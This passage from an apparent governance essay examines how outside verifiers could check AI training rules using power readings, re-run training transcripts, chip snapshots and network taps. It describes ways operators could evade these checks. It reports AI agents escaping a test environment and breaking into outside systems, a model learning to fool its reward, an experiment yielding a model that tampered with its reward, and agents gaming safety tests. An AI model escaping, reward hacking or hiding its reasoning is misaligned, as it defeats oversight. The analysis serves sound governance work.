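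The verifier might be able to ignore scattered alarms and investigate only large groups of them. At Kimpson's rate, the site would have a false alarm about every three seconds, while a hidden run on 1,000 chips should set off hundreds at once. This approach would miss small jobs, however, and a routine software update might set off alarms on thousands of chips together.

### How much undeclared work a power trace leaves possible

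Another way to check a declaration is to ask whether the energy adds up. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues divide the energy a chip uses into three parts:

*total energy = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead*

Overhead is the energy the chip uses for anything other than computing. The verifier reads the total energy from a trusted meter and takes the number of operations from the declaration, assuming for now that the declared work ran. It knows the other quantities only within ranges. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values in the data, where the data sits in memory and the chip's voltage.

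The verifier has to accept any total that the declared work could have used at its most expensive. If the work actually used less, the difference could have powered something else. This gives an upper limit:

*hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + range of overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation*

On an A100, 16-bit operations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), a range of 1.09. The overhead varied by 41 watts, and the cheapest hidden operation cost 0.51 picojoules. The chip can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the declared work uses 42 percent of that capacity, or 131 trillion operations per second:

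- the uncertainty about the declared work is 131 trillion × 1.09 picojoules = 143 watts;
- adding the uncertainty about overhead gives 184 watts;
- 184 watts could power 184 / 0.51 = about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, which is 1.16 times the chip's capacity.

This is the worst case because declaring less work would reduce the uncertainty about its energy use, and declaring more would leave less spare time on the chip. The result can exceed 1 because hidden work might use 8-bit numbers, which an A100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. If hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as the researchers think secret training of a frontier model very likely would, the limit is 0.66.

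The calculation is deliberately conservative because it combines extremes that might never occur together. But tests on real hardware showed that the worst case is at least 0.41, so a power meter alone is a weak check even when the verifier knows the format of the declared work.

More information and stronger assumptions lower the limit. Each row of the table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The last column applies the limit to the training run from the opening example, which is hidden on 10,000 A100s and trains a 70-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens.

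| Added condition | Limit, as a share of capacity | Minimum time for the hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 13 days |
| It has re-run the declared work under observed conditions and measured its energy | 0.34 | 46 days |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two measured samples of a language model | 0.071 | 219 days |
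| The chip's overhead never falls to that of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 | 264 days |

The times are only illustrative, because the researchers measured individual chips and don't offer a version of the limit for a whole facility.

The second row applies only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips during the run. Clock speed and voltage change together, and Kimpson and colleagues estimate that they can alter the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Without knowing the clock speed, the verifier can re-run the work and still get a limit near 1. The researchers say there is no usable way to observe the clock yet, though an antenna beside the rack might eventually work. The 0.34 figure also depends on the verifier's measurement being within 0.05 picojoules of the true value. That is plausible for cards of the same model, but for a different vendor's chips, an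 error of 0.2 picojoules would raise the limit to about 0.54.

The third row is an assumption about what an operator would want to hide. The operations that use the least energy multiply zeros and compute nothing useful. Operations in an 8-bit version of part of a real language model use at least 2.53 picojoules each, about five times as much. Other useful work might use less, and Kimpson and colleagues present the last two rows as a case study rather than a general guarantee.

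Even at 0.059, the hidden capacity of 10,000 chips could in principle fine-tune the same model on 100 million tokens in under four minutes. An energy check might make secret pretraining very slow, but it is unlikely to rule out secret fine-tuning.

### Re-running samples of declared training

The energy calculation assumes that the declared work ran. To confirm this, the verifier needs evidence that the declared code and data produced the declared model. With that evidence, it can also check the training method and the objective, because the declaration contains both.

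In Shavit's scheme, the operator keeps a *training transcript* for each run, containing the training settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and checkpoints saved during training. The operator gives the verifier hashes of these records, so it can't change them later without the verifier noticing. To test the segment between two consecutive checkpoints, trusted chips load the first, train on the declared data with the declared code, and compare the result with the second.

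This can distinguish runs that give the same power readings. Suppose an operator declares that it used DPO to train a model to refuse requests for malware, but swapped the preferred and rejected answers. If the verifier reran the declared training from the same checkpoint, its copy would move toward refusal, while the operator's next checkpoint would have moved toward compliance. For reinforcement learning, the verifier could recompute the rewards from the stored rollouts and check that training used those rewards. It could also count how many steps used reinforcement learning.

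Re-running only a random sample of segments saves computation. If a run has 1,000 segments and 50 are false, re-running 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false segment and takes 6 percent of the original computation. But if only one segment is false, the chance is 6 percent. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also testing every segment in ways that take little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes.

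A matching result is not quite proof. Baker and colleagues distinguish two requirements. *Faithfulness* means that running the declared work produces the claimed result. *Uniqueness* means that nobody could in practice create such a record without running the declared work. Uniqueness is harder to establish, because the operator writes the record and may design it to pass.

Proof-of-training-data, a protocol that Choi and colleagues published in 2023, tries to rule out invented records with further tests. It requires the initial weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, so that the operator can't choose them to suit a false record. The verifier also checks each checkpoint for signs that the model has memorized the data it should have been trained on most recently.

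Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the code too. Training code would have to fit this form:

*new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)*

*gradient = derivative of the loss on the current batch with respect to the weights*

The update rule *u* must be simple, for example under 10,000 characters of code. The verifier runs each part of the program in isolation and can replace the backward pass with its own. This makes it much harder to fake training by copying in weights from elsewhere. The verifier can then concentrate on the forward pass and the loss function, where it would also look for the formula of the objective.

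These defences have had few experimental tests, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find a way around them. The defences fit reinforcement learning least well, because the model generates its training data, called rollouts, as training proceeds, so the operator can't fix a random order for the data in advance. The verifier would have to check how the operator generated the rollouts as well as how it trained on them.

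Re-execution also can't establish what the data means. An operator might disguise biological sequences as something harmless, and the declared training would still reproduce perfectly. Baker and colleagues suggest tracing samples of the data to their origin, comparing their statistics with those of ordinary text, and having a capable AI model read them. All three checks require judgement about the data's content, which chip measurements can't replace.

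### Rounding errors and trade secrets

An honest operator's results may not match the verifier's exactly. Chips round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In a number format that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,010. The order can vary between runs, and different chips can round differently. Training carries these small differences forward from step to step.

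The verifier can eliminate the random variation between runs, which may be expensive, or allow for a normal amount of it, which gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat. In some training experiments by Choi and colleagues, this variation seems to have been small compared with the signs of a false record. Re-running short segments should also help, because the differences have less time to grow.

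Secrecy is a greater obstacle politically, because the re-execution has to use the operator's real code, data and weights. Baker and colleagues propose *trusted clusters*, small groups of chips that both sides secure. The verifier supplies the machines and makes sure they run the verification tests correctly. The operator controls everything that leaves the cluster, perhaps including radio signals, and can limit the output to little more than whether the run passed.

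If the verifier buys the same chips as the operator, it also has to consider that the manufacturer may have built in hidden functions that favour the operator. Running a converted version of the code on different hardware would guard against this, but would make the rounding problem worse.

### Linking transcripts to chips

A genuine transcript of one run contains no information about another run that the operator never declared. The random snapshots in Shavit's scheme are meant to expose undeclared runs, because the operator has to match each snapshot to a transcript.

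Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Take an operator with 100,000 H100s and a rule that limits training runs to 2.56 × 10²⁴ operations. Snapshots from before a run passes the limit prove nothing, so he considers a run that goes on to twice the limit:

1. At peak speed, the second half of the run takes 29,600 chip-days, which means 987 chips for 30 days.
2. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95 percent of these chips store at least one in that time.
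3. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.94 percent chance of holding evidence.
4. Inspecting 245 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that does.

Repeating this every month takes about 3,000 inspections a year. With a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations, 60 a year would be enough, because the run would occupy far more of the chips.

The scheme is much weaker for small runs. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about one chip-day, so there is roughly a 90 percent chance that no snapshot of it exists.

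### Workload certificates and network records

Chips could also produce the evidence themselves. In a design that Baker and colleagues outline, each chip starts only with approved system software. The operator declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data are stored. The software checks the declaration and signs a *workload certificate*, a record that particular code and data produced a particular model. Chips could also keep a secure count of the certificates they issue, so that the operator can't delete one unnoticed.

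Certificates would give the verifier the most precise evidence, because the software has direct access to the computation, but they would depend entirely on the security of chips that the operator holds. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Flaws in a chip's circuits usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

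Network taps could provide some of the same evidence without relying on the operator's chips. They would record samples of the data moving through the cluster, including the small programs the chips run. Trusted chips would re-run some of those programs to check whether they do what the operator says. A false transcript would then also have to match the recorded values, which should make it harder to invent. In 2025, however, Baker and colleagues listed analyzing this traffic as an open problem.

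### Accounting for the chips' time

Power and current readings can help to show whether the declared work accounts for nearly all the chips' activity.

The simplest method is to count chip-hours. Suppose an operator declares a run of 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and power meters show 10,000 H100s active for 12 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours. At half of peak speed, the declared run needs about 2.33 million chip-hours, which leaves 550,000, or 19 percent, unexplained. The operator might have used them for a second run, or the declared run might have reached only 40 percent of peak speed and used them all itself.

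The other two methods are the energy limit and the signature check. Each of the three can partly make up for the others' weaknesses. For example, an operator who lengthens the declared run to explain the missing hours also has to match the longer run's energy use and pattern of current.

Accounting also supports re-execution, because a limit on undeclared computation leaves the operator less capacity for inventing a false transcript.

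Baker and colleagues expect accounting with external sensors to suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computation. They warn that this share becomes more dangerous over time, as developers learn to reach the same capabilities with less computation.

These checks apply only to chips the verifier knows about. An undeclared data centre would have no current probes or network taps, and its owner would submit no transcripts. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Baker and colleagues add random checks of chips' locations throughout their lifetimes, whistleblower protection, and ordinary intelligence work. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to find, and hundreds of thousands were already in use when Shavit wrote in 2023.

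## What rules on training methods would require

The evidence a verifier needs depends on the rule it is enforcing. A limit on the amount of training requires measuring that amount, while a ban on certain rewards requires finding out what a program does with a few kilobytes of scores. The table lists five possible rules, from easiest to hardest to check.

| Rule | What the verifier must establish | Strongest evidence | Hardest innocent case |
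|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Total operations that went into one model | Chip-hours, power readings, training transcripts | Many small jobs run one after another on a large cluster |
| Inference only | No chip updated any weights | Current probes, signature checks, slow links between pods | An operator replacing one permitted model with another |
| No reinforcement learning above a set scale | Which rollouts went into which training run | Weight deliveries, delays that spread between pools | Pretraining with frequent evaluations |
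| No long-horizon planning agents | How far ahead the rewards teach the model to plan | Reward code, tests of the model | An agent doing one long, closely specified task |
| No rewards based on written reasoning | What the reward program reads | Re-execution of the reward program | A safety monitor that reads all the reasoning |

### Limits on training compute

Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but don't cap it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that both approaches relied on developers' own figures,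 with no independent technical check.

Proposals for international agreements go further. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would require an authority to approve training in advance.

At half of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so 10,000 of them would reach the EU threshold in about 23 days. A verifier with power readings from the site would almost certainly detect that much activity, but might not be able to tell whether a run crossed the threshold. In 20 days, the same chips would perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations at 50 percent of peak speed, which is below the threshold, and 1.04 × 10²⁵ at 60 percent, which is above it. A limit on chip-hours would avoid this uncertainty, but regulators would have to revise it for each new generation of chips.

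Chips could also count their own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which 10,000 security blocks spread across each chip track a licensed allowance of computation. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would add at most 0.5 percent to an H100's 80 billion transistors. But the paper cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

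Even a perfect count for each chip would not show whether a model complied with the rule, because many small jobs can add up to the same total as one large run. The verifier would also need to know which chips worked together and when each job began, or have transcripts of the training.

### Modified models in EU law

A company that trains someone else's model further may become legally responsible for the result. Under an indicative criterion in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the company counts as the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

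Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴, is enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. This would take 10,000 H100s about five days at half of peak speed. Fine-tuning on 1 billion tokens takes 5,000 times fewer operations than training on 5 trillion. A company could therefore fine-tune the model to write malware without coming near the criterion, although other laws might apply.

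The EU criterion also relies on self-reporting. Companies can estimate their compute from the number of chips and hours used, or from the size of the model and its training data. An outside verifier could make the same estimates, but would have to use the company's figures. To check the ratio independently, the verifier would need records of two training runs, perhaps by different companies and years apart.

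The Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation as part of training compute, so a complete total would include some inference. Hardware readings alone may not show which training run used the synthetic data.

### Allowing only inference

Scher and colleagues proposed an agreement in 2025 that would restrict large training runs but allow inference. A strict inference-only rule would forbid small training runs too, so the verifier would have to be confident that no chip had updated any weights, even in a LoRA job lasting a few minutes.

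Scher and Thiergart think classifying workloads from power readings would be difficult if a well-resourced government were trying to evade detection. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because they could then record correctly labelled examples of the operator's own work. They also suggest making training impractical by slowing the links between chips or by developing chips that can only run inference. They list inference-only chips among the technologies whose development has to start early.

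A simpler option is to switch off chips that the verifier can't check. Koopmanschap and Barten include this in the set of controls they consider sufficient for monitored sites. A power meter reading is good evidence that a chip is off, regardless of which training method the operator might have used on it.

Replacing one permitted model with another changes the weights in memory, just as training does. To tell them apart under a complete ban on training, the verifier could keep a register of hashes for every model that existed when the ban began. Weights that matched no entry would suggest that someone had trained a new model. However, operators also convert models to smaller number formats, which changes the hash, so they would have to register each converted copy too. Because permitted inference can produce rollouts or synthetic data, the ban would also have to cover every site that could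 use them for training.

### Limiting the scale of reinforcement learning

OpenAI applied something like this rule to itself in August 2026. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was on hold while smaller training runs continued.

A binding rule would have to define scale, including which operations count toward it. Suppose the rule set a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and an operator trained on a quarter of the tokens it generated. Generation would then account for about 57 percent of all operations. If the rule counted only training, the whole run could use more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations and stay within the limit. If it also counted generation, the verifier would have to link the rollouts to the trainers.

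An operator could also divide one long run into several short ones, each starting from the last checkpoint of the previous run, so the rule would have to apply to the total reinforcement learning in a model's history. Hashes of each run's starting and final weights could establish that history, if the verifier had a reliable way to obtain them.

Pretraining with frequent evaluations is the hardest innocent explanation to rule out. The verifier would have to show that the generated text, or scores based on it, affected later weight updates.

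### Banning long-horizon planning agents

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues proposed a ban on building sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, which are systems designed to prefer plans that they expect to serve a goal better over a long period. Such an agent might gain more reward by taking control of the system that provides the reward and stopping people from interfering. A capable agent might also recognize a safety test and behave well until it was over. Cohen and colleagues therefore don't think testing can establish that these agents are safe, and they want strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

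The planning horizon may depend on a single number, the *discount factor* γ, which lies between 0 and 1. Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps in the future by γ*ᵗ*. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.003 percent of its value when γ = 0.9, and about 90 percent when γ = 0.999. Changing γ affects how far ahead the agent learns to plan, but the chip still performs the same operations.

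Long rollouts are only weak evidence of a long horizon. A programming agent might work for six hours, mostly waiting for other programs to finish, while its rewards depend only on whether each small step succeeds. Another model might write a one-page business plan in under a minute and be rewarded based on a second model's prediction of the plan's profit over ten years. In hardware readings, the programming agent would appear to have the longer horizon.

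The ban would also apply only to sufficiently capable agents, so regulators would have to set a capability threshold. They would need to test the model or use a proxy such as training compute. Controls on the necessary chips would be easier to check from outside than a ban on the objective.

### Rewards based on written reasoning

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rule that the company tries to follow when it trains its Claude models. The rule is not to train on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, because this could teach the model to hide its real reasoning.

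An operator violates the rule when the text of the model's reasoning affects the reward. Even when the reward depends only on the final answer, reinforcement learning usually makes the reasoning that led to a good answer more likely, so the weight updates cover the reasoning tokens whether or not the operator follows the rule.

Anthropic accidentally broke its own rule against training on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs. It traced the problem to several errors in how it had set up its training environments, which it had failed to prevent despite having full access to the code and rewards. An outsider with only power readings would have had almost no chance of finding the problem.

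Safety monitors that read all of a model's reasoning already exist. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reinforcement learning with tools for its more capable models. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to larger systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used for the inference being monitored. A verifier that treated extra passes over the reasoning as evidence of a violation might mistake a good safety monitor for a breach of the rule.

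Rerunning the reward program would give much better evidence. An inspector could change the reasoning in a stored rollout, leave the answer alone and see whether the score changed. This would also detect a simple word filter that ran on an ordinary processor. But the verifier would have to confirm that training used this program and no other source of rewards.

### The pauses of August 2026

Two pauses in August 2026 show what these difficulties would mean in practice. Suppose a verifier had working sensors on every chip and network link at OpenAI and Anthropic but couldn't see any code or data.

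On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause followed an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) was broader, but the article reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. An outsider who took the headline literally would have found training on OpenAI's chips and might have concluded that the company was lying.

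The hold on OpenAI's largest planned run would have been the easiest claim to check. The verifier could have looked for large groups of generators that repeatedly received weights from the same trainers, and reported the size of the largest group. Without knowing the planned run's size, it couldn't have determined whether OpenAI had started a slightly smaller version instead.

The two-week pause would have been harder to confirm. A fall in weight deliveries to large groups of generators would have been consistent with OpenAI's account, but no sensor could have shown which models the company intended to deploy. Total power might also have stayed high if OpenAI had moved the freed chips to serving customers. After the incident, OpenAI had also paused some inference in its research clusters, including runs that could execute code, and that alone might have reduced the number of rollouts that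 used tools.

The verifier would also have needed to keep recordings from before the announcement. OpenAI described the two-week pause after much or all of it had passed, so sensors installed on 18 August would have been too late.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with their tools and scoring programs) for several weeks. The company said that most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, while some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated monitor.

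If much of Anthropic's reinforcement learning stopped, generation and weight deliveries should have fallen enough for a verifier to notice. But the verifier couldn't have told from the readings which environments Anthropic had paused. Suppose each training step used 128 prompts, 13 of them from high-risk environments. Anthropic could replace those 13 with ordinary programming tasks and run the same number of rollouts with the same model. The answers might become shorter, or the processors that run the tools less busy, but an ordinary change of training material could have the same effects.

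Two earlier decisions at Anthropic would have been even harder to recognize. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after seeing signs that a model was learning to fool its reward system. On the network, this would have looked like a restart from a checkpoint after a hardware failure. In April, it stopped changing its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. A freeze on changes to training tasks leaves no obvious trace in hardware readings.

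### Later pauses and proposals

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September, for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 23 October, the company said it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October. If that is right, sensors at the data centres might have revealed the restart three weeks before OpenAI announced it.

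OpenAI also barred internet access during frontier training, and this rule is unusually well suited to physical checks. A verifier could tap the connections at the edge of the training cluster without needing to know the model's objective. The main complication would be permitted traffic, such as software updates and monitoring data, which would have to pass through known connections.

UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next pause postponed the pretraining of its upcoming flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to strengthen security and alignment, and continued smaller-scale research.

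Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, objects that no one outside Anthropic could audit the delay. Outsiders could not audit the original schedule, but if sensors covered every site Anthropic used, they could show that it ran no very large pretraining job in December, because such a job would occupy thousands of connected chips for weeks. The post also mentions that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which is another kind of evidence because a false statement there carries legal risk.

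Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. During such a wait, a researcher could use the same model on the same chips to write code for either a safety experiment or a better training method, so a verifier would have to see the work itself to tell which.

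Amodei's proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, might be able to check purposes, rewards and changes to the training code. Using them would give up much of the secrecy that hardware monitoring is meant to preserve.

### Should rules limit quantities or methods?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarizes the usual argument for limiting quantities of compute, which is that compute is detectable, governments can restrict access to it, and operations are measurable. Algorithms and data are much easier to copy and hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, international proposals therefore rely largely on controlling chips.

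Training methods also change faster than treaties do. Scher and Thiergart warn that workload recognition depends on how developers currently build models. A detector that relies on synchronized updates works less well when training becomes asynchronous, and one that relies on optimizer updates might fail completely if developers adopted a method without them. A rule that named today's methods could become obsolete in the same way.

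But improvements in training also weaken limits on the amount of training compute, because developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Regulators can lower the limit, but smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site of about that size could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

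The case for regulating methods is that models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developer trains it. In an experiment that supports this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat to earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic chose the environments to produce bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would do so. But a limit on total compute would not stop a developer from using such environments.

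Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement might eventually have to cover post-training or inference. They use pretraining compute partly as a substitute for a better rule, which would require developers to make a convincing safety case. They think researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to define that rule clearly.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limiting a result of training instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that in November 2026 he proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. He set no initial limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that companies use different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity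 measured after pretraining.

A perplexity limit would require access to the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but show how a company could manipulate the measure. If a model could never write the letter Z, its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors would have to read the training algorithms and data to catch subtler manipulation. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

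In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a broader pause on AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Under a broad pause, a verifier wouldn't have to distinguish good rewards from bad ones, but would still have to distinguish research from permitted inference unless operators switched the chips off.

Governments could use quantities such as compute to decide which training runs to inspect, and rules on methods to decide what inspectors look for. The EU already does something similar by requiring developers who cross its compute threshold to assess risks. Inspectors with access to a large run could examine its rewards and environments. However, this approach could miss harmful fine-tuning, which can use very little compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes roughly 1/240,000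 of the compute set by the EU threshold.
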